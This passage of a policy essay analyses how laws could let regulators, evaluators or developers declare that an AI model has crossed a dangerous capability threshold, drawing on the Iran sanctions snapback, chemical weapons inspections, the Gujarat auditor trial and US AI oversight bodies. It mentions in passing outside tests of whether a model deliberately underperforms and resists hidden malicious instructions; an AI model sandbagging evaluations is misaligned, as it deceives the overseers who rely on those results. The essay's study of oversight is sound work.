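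Extra bodies soon add little to the detection of real crossings. If V = +1, one body declares 84% of the time, at least one of two does so 97.5% of the time, and at least one of three 99.6%. A fourth body raises the detection rate by less than half a percentage point and the false alarm rate by nearly ten points.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Under a two-key trigger, the less alarmed keyholder decides, so errors lead to too few declarations. The curse is therefore as much an argument against two-key triggers as against any-party ones.

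### Testing the remedies

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The bodies could share their evidence before anyone acts. Each could require a higher estimate before acting, to account for the others not having acted. Or they could defer to the group, by voting or by letting one chosen member decide. The table applies their model to four bodies. Its second row uses their result that each of four bodies should act only if its own estimate is above 1, when the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

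| How four bodies decide | Chance of a false alarm when V = −1 | Chance of declaring when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one acts on its own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| Any one acts, but only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One body, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the four must agree | 1.4% | 88% |
| All four average their estimates | 2.3% | 98% |

Sharing evidence does best overall, because it eliminates nearly all the false alarms and lowers detection by only two points. But this result assumes that the bodies share honestly and then agree, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree when they all have the same facts. Sharing also takes time, and some evidence is dangerous to pass around, such as a working method for breaking into hardened systems. A rule could require a body to show the others its evidence a few days before it declares,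 but let it go ahead even if they disagree. The wait has to be short and fixed so that nobody can use sharing to stall.

Deferring to the group works well in the model but defeats much of the purpose of an any-party trigger. If most of the bodies are timid or captured, a vote will block the warning one honest body would have given. If each body instead requires stronger evidence before declaring, an honest body can still give the warning alone, though few real institutions will calculate how much to discount their own judgment.

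Limiting who may act is the easiest remedy to write into law. In the model, two or three bodies provide almost all the benefit, so a long list makes sense only if many of them are likely to be unwilling or unable to act. It also seems wise to leave rival developers off the list, because they would gain from a competitor's halt.

A different objection is that history doesn't support this much caution. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that people used to be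 too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have brought independent action closer to the right level.

That second reply matters for AI thresholds because, if regulators and evaluators are already reluctant to accuse powerful companies, an any-party trigger might produce about the right number of declarations, or still too few. The model can't show which, because it leaves out what a body risks by speaking up. Arms control gives some evidence, because two agreements have let a single state start a process that most others could not easily stop.

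### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions resolution. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) got around this by changing what the Council would vote on:

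1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes a resolution within 10 days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution does not pass, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A veto at the second step therefore brings the sanctions back. The state that gave notice can stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the issue is resolved. The only standard of evidence is what that state believes.

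The United States tried to use this "snapback" on 20 August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected in writing that a state that had withdrawn could not use it, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). In a legal argument published by the United Nations (2020), the US replied that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a right that did not depend on what it did about the deal. The resolution does list the United States by name, which gives this argument some support. But Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could take no further action without a consensus. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* quotes a statement by opponents of the sanctions that says UN staff also declined to restore them.

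The rules did not let a majority cancel a notification, but thirteen members effectively cancelled one by denying that the US was still on the list. An AI law that let "accredited evaluators", for example, declare a threshold crossed could have the same problem if a company disputed whether an evaluator's accreditation was still valid.

France, Germany and the UK (the "E3") used the snapback successfully on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) recounts that China, Russia and Iran called the E3's notification "null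 and void", partly because the E3 had kept some of their own sanctions. The UK answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, GMT. Most of the Council agreed with the E3, so this was hardly a case of one party overriding everyone else. Voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than whether to restore them, still mattered because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them, even with nine members in favour.

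The timing is the best evidence about overuse. By the E3's account, Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019. The three governments started the deal's internal dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years to use the snapback, which they called a last resort. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so they acted about seven weeks before then, and did so together even though any one of them could have acted alone. The delay may have been good diplomacy, since talks were going on for part of that time, but the three governments don't seem to have been too quick to declare.

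The response was also easier to start than to sustain. Iran moved to suspend a new inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A year later Russia and China ended independent monitoring of the restored sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026) by using an ordinary veto against a resolution that had 11 votes in favour (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The reversed vote had covered the sanctions but not the experts who monitored them. An AI law would have the same gap if any body could declare a crossing but the inspectors who enforced the response needed everyone's approval.

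### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, similarly lets any member state demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members disagree or don't answer in time. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

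IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* says a member can also ask the Council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if doubts remain after 60 days, request a special session of all the members. A challenge inspection is much quicker and harder to stop than this process. But it only starts an investigation, whereas the snapback restored sanctions, so a mistaken inspection request should do much less harm than a mistaken snapback.

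No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, and no request appears to have become public since. If the curse were the main danger, such an easy and fairly cheap trigger should have produced many unnecessary inspections. Governments had plenty of suspicions to act on. The United States attacked Syrian chemical weapons sites with missiles in April 2018, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why a government with good enough intelligence to bomb those sites had not asked for an inspection of them.

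Governments probably hold back for several reasons. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can say they have cleared it. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information and may face a demand for an inspection in return. Governments also had other options in Syria, where the UN and the Convention's own organisation set up special missions to investigate chemical attacks.

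The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations without anyone having to request one. Deterrence can't fully explain the lack of requests, though, because investigators found repeated chemical attacks in Syria after it joined the treaty. After so many years without a request, the first would also look like an extreme step, which makes each government more reluctant to make it.

AI evaluators would have similar reasons to stay quiet. An independent evaluator usually depends on a developer's goodwill for early access to its models, and a wrong declaration could end that access. A government institute might worry about damaging its country's leading AI company. The two precedents suggest that disuse is the greater danger, at least among states. But two cases are not many, and accusing a company may be easier than accusing a government.

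### When everyone waits for someone else

A long list of bodies can even make silence more likely. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but whoever acts bears the cost. Suppose n bodies all know that a model has crossed a threshold. Each gains b if somebody declares, and declaring costs the declarer c, which is less than b. If they all use the same strategy and cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody declares is

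(c / b)^(n / (n − 1)).

If all the bodies believe the same thing and the burden of declaring is 30% of the benefit, the chance that nobody declares is 9% with two bodies, 16% with three and 26% with ten. By contrast, adding bodies always makes a declaration more likely in the model of the curse, where the bodies differ in what they believe and declaring carries no burden.

A fixed order would largely stop each body from waiting for another to declare. If everyone knows that the regulator is supposed to declare first, it can't assume that someone else will, and the others need to step in only if it misses its deadline. Another remedy is to require every body to publish a yes or no on each model it tests. A body that thinks the threshold has been crossed would then have to lie to avoid saying so, which is much harder than saying nothing.

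### The draft treaty on superintelligence

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but requires approval before an inspection can start. Any party could request an inspection of a suspected site, but an Executive Council initially consisting of the United States and China would have to approve it by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote.

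The draft also includes a right to raise a concern. The accused party would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but any finding of a violation would again need consensus.

In other places the draft lets one party act alone. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country's inspectors could block a run. A single party with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty could also take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are meant to be a last resort, and the Executive Council would review them afterwards.

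A party could thus bomb a data centre on its own judgment but could not insist on inspecting it first. This seems backwards, because the unilateralist's curse is worst when the action is irreversible, and an inspection is the easiest way to find out whether a suspicion is mistaken. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that no treaty can stop states from defending themselves, and they chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling. That is realistic, but it is also a reason to make it easier for a party to get an inspection than to launch a strike.

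### What false alarms do to later warnings

The precedents suggest that frequent false alarms are unlikely between governments, but AI bodies might behave differently, especially if declaring had few consequences for them. In the earlier example with a 10% prior, about 71% of declarations would be false if any of three bodies could make one. The rate was similar for US tornado warnings, about 74% of which were false over one five-year period, so they are a useful test of whether frequent false alarms make people stop listening.

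Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the area and period over which the share was calculated. False alarms and shorter warning times had roughly equal effects. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

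These are large effects, and deaths are the outcome that matters. But the data don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect among residents of the southeastern US. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents' impressions of that share were unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter. Together, the two studies make some loss of trust plausible but leave its size quite uncertain.

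Forecasters have since adopted "a higher threshold for warning", with no change in their skill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Bodies on an AI list might do the same after a few embarrassing mistakes, and the any-party trigger would then lose some of the sensitivity that was its main attraction.

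The comparison with tornadoes probably understates the problem in one respect, because a false tornado warning sends a family to the basement for perhaps half an hour, while a false declaration about AI could halt a company's research for months. The few officials and executives who receive these declarations would also remember every mistake, and a legislature could abolish the power after one or two. This strengthens the case for attaching only provisional measures that cause little disruption to a lone declaration.

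Even a small loss of trust could cancel the benefit of the any-party trigger. In the earlier example, any-of-three caught about 99% of real crossings and two-of-three about 90%. If the extra false alarms made the authorities just 10% less likely to act on a declaration, they would respond to no more real crossings under the any-party trigger than under the two-of-three rule.

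## Capture of the certifying bodies

Most of the errors discussed so far have been honest ones, but a certifying body can also give the wrong answer because someone with an interest in the outcome controls it. The triggers differ widely in how many bodies that person would have to control.

### What counts as capture

A captured body serves an interest that it should judge independently. From the outside, it can look like a body that makes honest errors, lacks expertise or follows ordinary political direction, but the remedies differ.

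Better tests help a certifying body that is honest but makes mistakes, and more money and staff help one that can't check what a developer tells it. Neither does much when the body is captured, because it can explain away strong evidence as easily as weak evidence.

Political direction is harder to separate from capture, because elected governments are supposed to direct regulators. A legislature can reasonably decide that a missed crossing is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 50 times. A regulator that applies the lower figure isn't captured, even if developers lobbied for it. But a minister who tells the regulator to clear a particular model, whatever the tests found, is interfering with the finding. One test is whether the regulator would reach the same finding on the same evidence if the model belonged to a different company. Public instructions that apply to everyone and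 come before the results usually pass this test, while private instructions about one model usually fail it.

A captured certifying body can withhold a warranted declaration or issue a false one. A developer that wants to avoid a halt, or a government that wants to protect that developer, has reason to block a declaration, while a rival or a hostile government has reason to seek a false one. If the leading developer is three months ahead, a false declaration that stops its research for three months eliminates its lead.

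Suppressed declarations are probably a more common danger than forced ones. The developer nearly always has a motive to suppress a declaration, and nobody notices one that never happened. A forced declaration is a public accusation that the company will contest.

### How many bodies someone has to control

Under a k-of-n rule, k declarations are enough, so forcing a false one takes control of k bodies.

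To block a true declaration, someone has to leave fewer than k bodies free to make it. If they control b bodies, n − b remain free, so they need n − b < k. The smallest number that works is

b = n − k + 1.

This assumes that every free body detects the crossing. If some of them miss it, blocking takes fewer.

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so changing the number of votes required strengthens protection against one kind of capture only by weakening it against the other. Improving both requires more bodies.

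| Trigger | Bodies needed to block | Bodies needed to force | Outside bodies needed to block if the developer has a vote | Outside bodies needed to force if the developer has a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-key (2-of-2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Not possible |
| Any of three | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rebuttable | 1 | 1 | Developer has no vote | Developer has no vote |

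The last two columns matter because a developer that votes on its own model has a conflict of interest even if nobody has captured it. The vote also protects the developer, since under a two-key trigger nobody can declare that its model has crossed the threshold without its agreement. The two-key trigger is therefore the safest design for a company that fears a hostile government.

Under a rebuttable trigger, a captured regulator can block a declaration by doing nothing. It can also force one if it both makes declarations and judges rebuttals, although a court might later reverse the declaration. The design is no better protected against capture than a single regulator.

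A legal presumption helps somewhat, because a captured regulator then has to accept a bad rebuttal instead of doing nothing. One body can still block the trigger, but if the regulator has to publish its reasons, other people can challenge them.

### Bodies that share a funder or a superior

These counts overstate safety when the bodies depend on the same people, because safety depends on how many separate people or organisations would have to apply pressure. If two of three bodies belong to the same ministry, the minister alone can block or force a declaration under a two-of-three rule. Under an any-of-three rule, the minister could force a declaration through either of those bodies but would need to control the third as well to block one.

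Suppose each of three bodies has a 20% chance of suppressing a true declaration. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three suppress it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose the bodies have the same superior, who has a 10% chance of silencing all of them at once. To keep each body's total risk at 20%, let each also have an independent 11.1% risk when the superior does not intervene. The chance that an any-of-three trigger fails is then

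0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%.

That is more than twelve times the independent figure, and adding more bodies under the same superior could never bring it below 10%. The two-of-three rule's failure rate rises much less, from 10.4% to 13.1%. The two-key trigger's failure rate falls from 36% to 29%, because the two bodies' failures now overlap more often. It still fails most often of the three, but the any-party trigger has lost most of its advantage.

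A common funder has much the same effect as a common superior. Shared staff can have a subtler effect, because evaluators who expect to apply for jobs at the developer may go easy on it without being asked.

For automated AI research, the certifying bodies' most serious shared dependency may be their need for the developer's permission to test its internal models. One body with its own right of access would be more useful than several that need permission.

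Most people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that build them, so complete independence isn't a realistic goal. It is more practical to make the certifying bodies depend on different parties. For example, a levy on developers could fund one body, a government another and a charity a third. Each might still come under pressure, but no single person could easily pressure all three.

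### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

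The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

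The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

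Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the re-checks. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' figures, about 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

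The re-checks ruled out another explanation for the clustering, which was that a captured regulator had set the limit at a level plants could just meet. Honest readings would then also have clustered below it. An AI company can likewise influence both the definition of a threshold and the finding on whether it has been crossed. Re-checking test results would expose a false finding, but not a definition that the company had made too lenient.

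Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, where someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot separate the effect of each change. They argue that the changes support one another and that re-checks alone, for example, would be weak because an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The package did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

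### How far the trial carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Their trial is strong evidence that certification and formal penalties may not keep auditors honest when clients choose and pay them. AI auditors would face the same conflict of interest, but AI audits differ in several ways, so the size of the improvement may differ too.

Someone else can measure pollution again to check a reading, but whether a model could replace a company's research staff is a judgment on which two honest auditors might disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy on that judgment would reward them for guessing what the re-checker will say. Accuracy pay is more suitable for test scores, because a stored copy of a model, unlike the smoke from a chimney, doesn't change between visits, so a second team can run the same tests on it. Auditors could earn accuracy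 pay for the scores and be required to publish their reasons for the judgment.

There are also far fewer AI companies than polluting plants. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each false report has a 20% chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of at least one re-check. An AI auditor that falsified reports on all three of its clients would have only a 49% chance. The simple solution is to re-check every audit of a frontier developer, which would be affordable because there are so few developers. Random assignment is harder to fix. If only three firms are qualified, each will audit the same developer about every third year and will have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

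Honest reports probably reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. An honest AI audit would do less to change a developer's behaviour if nobody had the power to act on it.

The trial also provides little evidence about forced declarations, because the auditors had incentives only to be lenient. Random assignment and central payment should make it harder for a rival to choose a hostile auditor, but a government that controlled the central fund could still pressure every auditor it paid.

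### Auditors under the White House accord

In late 2026 the largest American developers were about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's plants used to. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that the accord calls for: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports.

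The administration met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

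| | Gujarat's old system | The trial | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company |
| Independent re-checks | Very few | 20% of readings | None announced |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

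The accord is weaker on the last row than the system that failed in Gujarat, where the regulator at least received the reports. A committee of independent directors is a better recipient than the managers whose work the auditor is judging, but the directors still have a duty to the company.

The accord's auditors will also assess whether a company's controls work, which is a different question from whether its model has crossed a threshold. An auditor could approve all of OpenAI's monitoring without forming a view on whether a model can automate research. The accord therefore doesn't add a second key to the developer's declaration.

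The companies will also help define good practice, because they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could weaken the standards and disadvantage smaller competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government kept its rulebook for frontier AI private after a White House meeting with leading developers, and that smaller labs objected. A small company can't easily contest a standard it isn't allowed to read, so secrecy would make a forced declaration easier, though it doesn't show that anyone has used the rules against a rival.

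Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In the accord, the companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to following them in the meantime.

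The best argument for the accord is speed. It should put auditors into six companies within about three months of the signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. But copying the Gujarat reforms wouldn't have to delay the accord much. The six companies could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second firm re-run a sample of the tests.

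### The government's testing center

The US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly known as CAISI, tests advanced AI models for safety and capabilities.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the US AI testing center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House, The Information reports* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

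In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), also describes a weak institution. The center's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

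Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was due to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but pointed to Trump's new AI task force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

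None of this proves capture. Coordination is a legitimate reason to reorganise an agency, and the center already answered to a political appointee, the Commerce Secretary. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding.

The end of publication seems more worrying than the new reporting line. When the center published its results, outsiders could compare them with other evaluators' results and ask about any differences. Without the reports, they can't tell whether the center found nothing or withheld what it found. Resuming publication would probably do more for the center's independence than moving three officials back to the Commerce Department.

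Who the certifying bodies report to still matters when designing a trigger. Suppose a law let CAISI, the Commerce Secretary or the director of national intelligence declare a crossing alone. One president could silence all three, so blocking a declaration would not require capturing each body separately. The three bills before Congress would also put their regulator in the Commerce Department. Adding a state attorney general or Britain's AI Security Institute to the list would help, because neither answers to the president, though the Institute would still need access to the developer's models.

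### Outside testing for self-improvement

Outside evaluators can be captured only where they exist. The essay on OpenAI's red line observed that nobody outside the company had evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) supports this. The card reports biology results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and CAISI, and cybersecurity results from Irregular, CAISI and the AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested whether the model would deliberately underperform. OpenAI ran all four of the self-improvement evaluations listed in the card.

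The card also contains a mistake that a second reader might have caught. Its self-improvement section concludes that "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model, did not reach the High threshold, but gives no such conclusion for GPT-5.5. This looks like text left over from an earlier card. The scores give little reason to think that GPT-5.5 had crossed the threshold. Its median score on the test of debugging OpenAI's research experiments was about 50%, not significantly better than its predecessor's. On 20 harder problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day, the best of the three models tested scored 5.8%.

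OpenAI may have done this work alone because three of the four evaluations use its own code, experiments or logs, which it would understandably hesitate to share. But the fourth, MLE-bench, uses public machine-learning competitions, so an outside evaluator could run it with access only to the model. For cybersecurity testing, OpenAI had already given CAISI and the AI Security Institute versions of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests.

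Outside testing has continued in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute evaluated the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning, and that Apollo Research evaluated it for deliberate underperformance. It also states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a security company, to test resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. None of these evaluations measures how well a model can do AI research, so they can't replace an outside test of self-improvement. The critic's finding is about GPT-5.5, though, and doesn't establish that every later model lacked such a test.

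An outside evaluator could avoid much of the confidentiality problem by building its own tests from open-source research projects. These would be less realistic than OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI would not have seen the questions or chosen which results to publish. A sharp difference between the two sets of results would be a good reason to let the evaluator inspect OpenAI's private tests.

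## Deadlock, time limits and defaults

Even an honest and competent body can fail to decide in time. The default then determines whether the threshold counts as crossed, so a party that prefers the default can win by preventing a decision.

### Three kinds of deadlock

In an open disagreement, all the bodies have answered, but their answers conflict. A November 2026 METR study of Anthropic shows how easily this could happen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's test requires the pace to have doubled, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of the increase. One honest certifier could settle on 1.6 times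 and conclude that the threshold had not been crossed, while another could settle on 2.3 and conclude that it had. Under Anthropic's policy, the company makes the determination, and METR's figure is only evidence.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a body that hasn't answered is short of staff, afraid of the consequences or waiting for the deadline to pass.

The bodies may also be unable to answer because they are still arguing with the developer about access to the evidence. This kind of deadlock is the most useful to a developer, because the developer can cause it alone and has legitimate reasons for doing so, such as trade secrets and security. Outsiders may lack evidence even after an assessment is finished. METR's study of Anthropic was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which makes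 the estimate hard for others to check.

A tie-breaking vote can resolve an open disagreement, but it doesn't help a body that has no data to vote on. A rule that closes the case after 30 days treats a developer that handed over everything the same as one that handed over nothing.

### Why each added consent favours the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of this problem in the 1990s. He calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a "veto player". A change can happen only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player can only shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same.

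Suppose several bodies must agree on how long to halt a developer's research, and the research continues if they don't. Each body has a preferred length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, so it will accept any halt up to twice as long as it prefers. A regulator that prefers six months will accept up to 12. If an evaluator that prefers four months must also agree, the limit falls to eight. If the developer must agree too and prefers one month, the limit falls to two, and if it prefers no halt, it can block a halt of any length.

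A fourth body that wants five months would change nothing, because it would accept every halt that the other three accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The number of consents required therefore matters less than how far apart the parties are, so three like-minded regulators may deadlock less often than one regulator and one developer.

Now suppose the law halts research for six months unless all the bodies agree to something else. The regulator already has what it wants and can refuse any change, so the developer needs its consent. The bodies and their preferences are the same as before, but the developer now loses from delay. The Iran snapback reversed the default in the same way, so that a veto could restore sanctions.

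Tsebelis's theory is about people who want different policies, whereas a threshold declaration is partly a finding of fact. Two evaluators who disagree may come to agree after one more test. The theory is therefore a better guide to the behavior of a developer with billions of dollars at stake than to that of two independent evaluators.

### The International Health Regulations

Public health has the longest experience of declaring emergencies against the wishes of the party with the best evidence. Under the International Health Regulations, countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). An affected country is in much the same position as an AI developer, because it usually sees the evidence first and can lose trade and tourism if an emergency is declared.

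The 1969 version of the Regulations covered six named diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. WHO depended on governments to report them, and governments often didn't. When SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, the Regulations did not require China to report it, because a new disease could not be on the list.

Countries agreed to a very different version of the International Health Regulations in 2005. They must now tell WHO about any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also act on other sources, such as news reports, and ask the government to verify them.

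WHO's Director-General makes the declaration. The text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The Director-General forms a preliminary view that an emergency is occurring and consults the affected country.
2. If they agree, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of experts what measures to recommend.
3. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency, and the Director-General then decides.

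Neither the affected country nor the committee can block the declaration. The country can argue its case to the committee, but stalling at the consultation stage gains it two days at most. In July 2022 the committee's members split nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, and the Director-General declared one anyway.

A split can still cause delay if the person with the final say wants the committee's backing. On 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee divided almost evenly over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 in that week. Some of the rise came from more testing, but the outbreak was clearly spreading fast enough to make a week a long delay.

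WHO's weakness is that it cannot investigate inside a country without that country's consent. Amendments adopted in 2024 strengthened its response slightly. If a country refuses to collaborate and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, where the old text said "may". Health Policy Watch reported criticism that the amendments contain no mechanism to make countries comply. An AI regulator could similarly publish a developer's refusal along with whatever evidence it had. This would put some pressure on the developer, but the regulator would still lack the evidence the developer withheld.

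### Ebola and influenza

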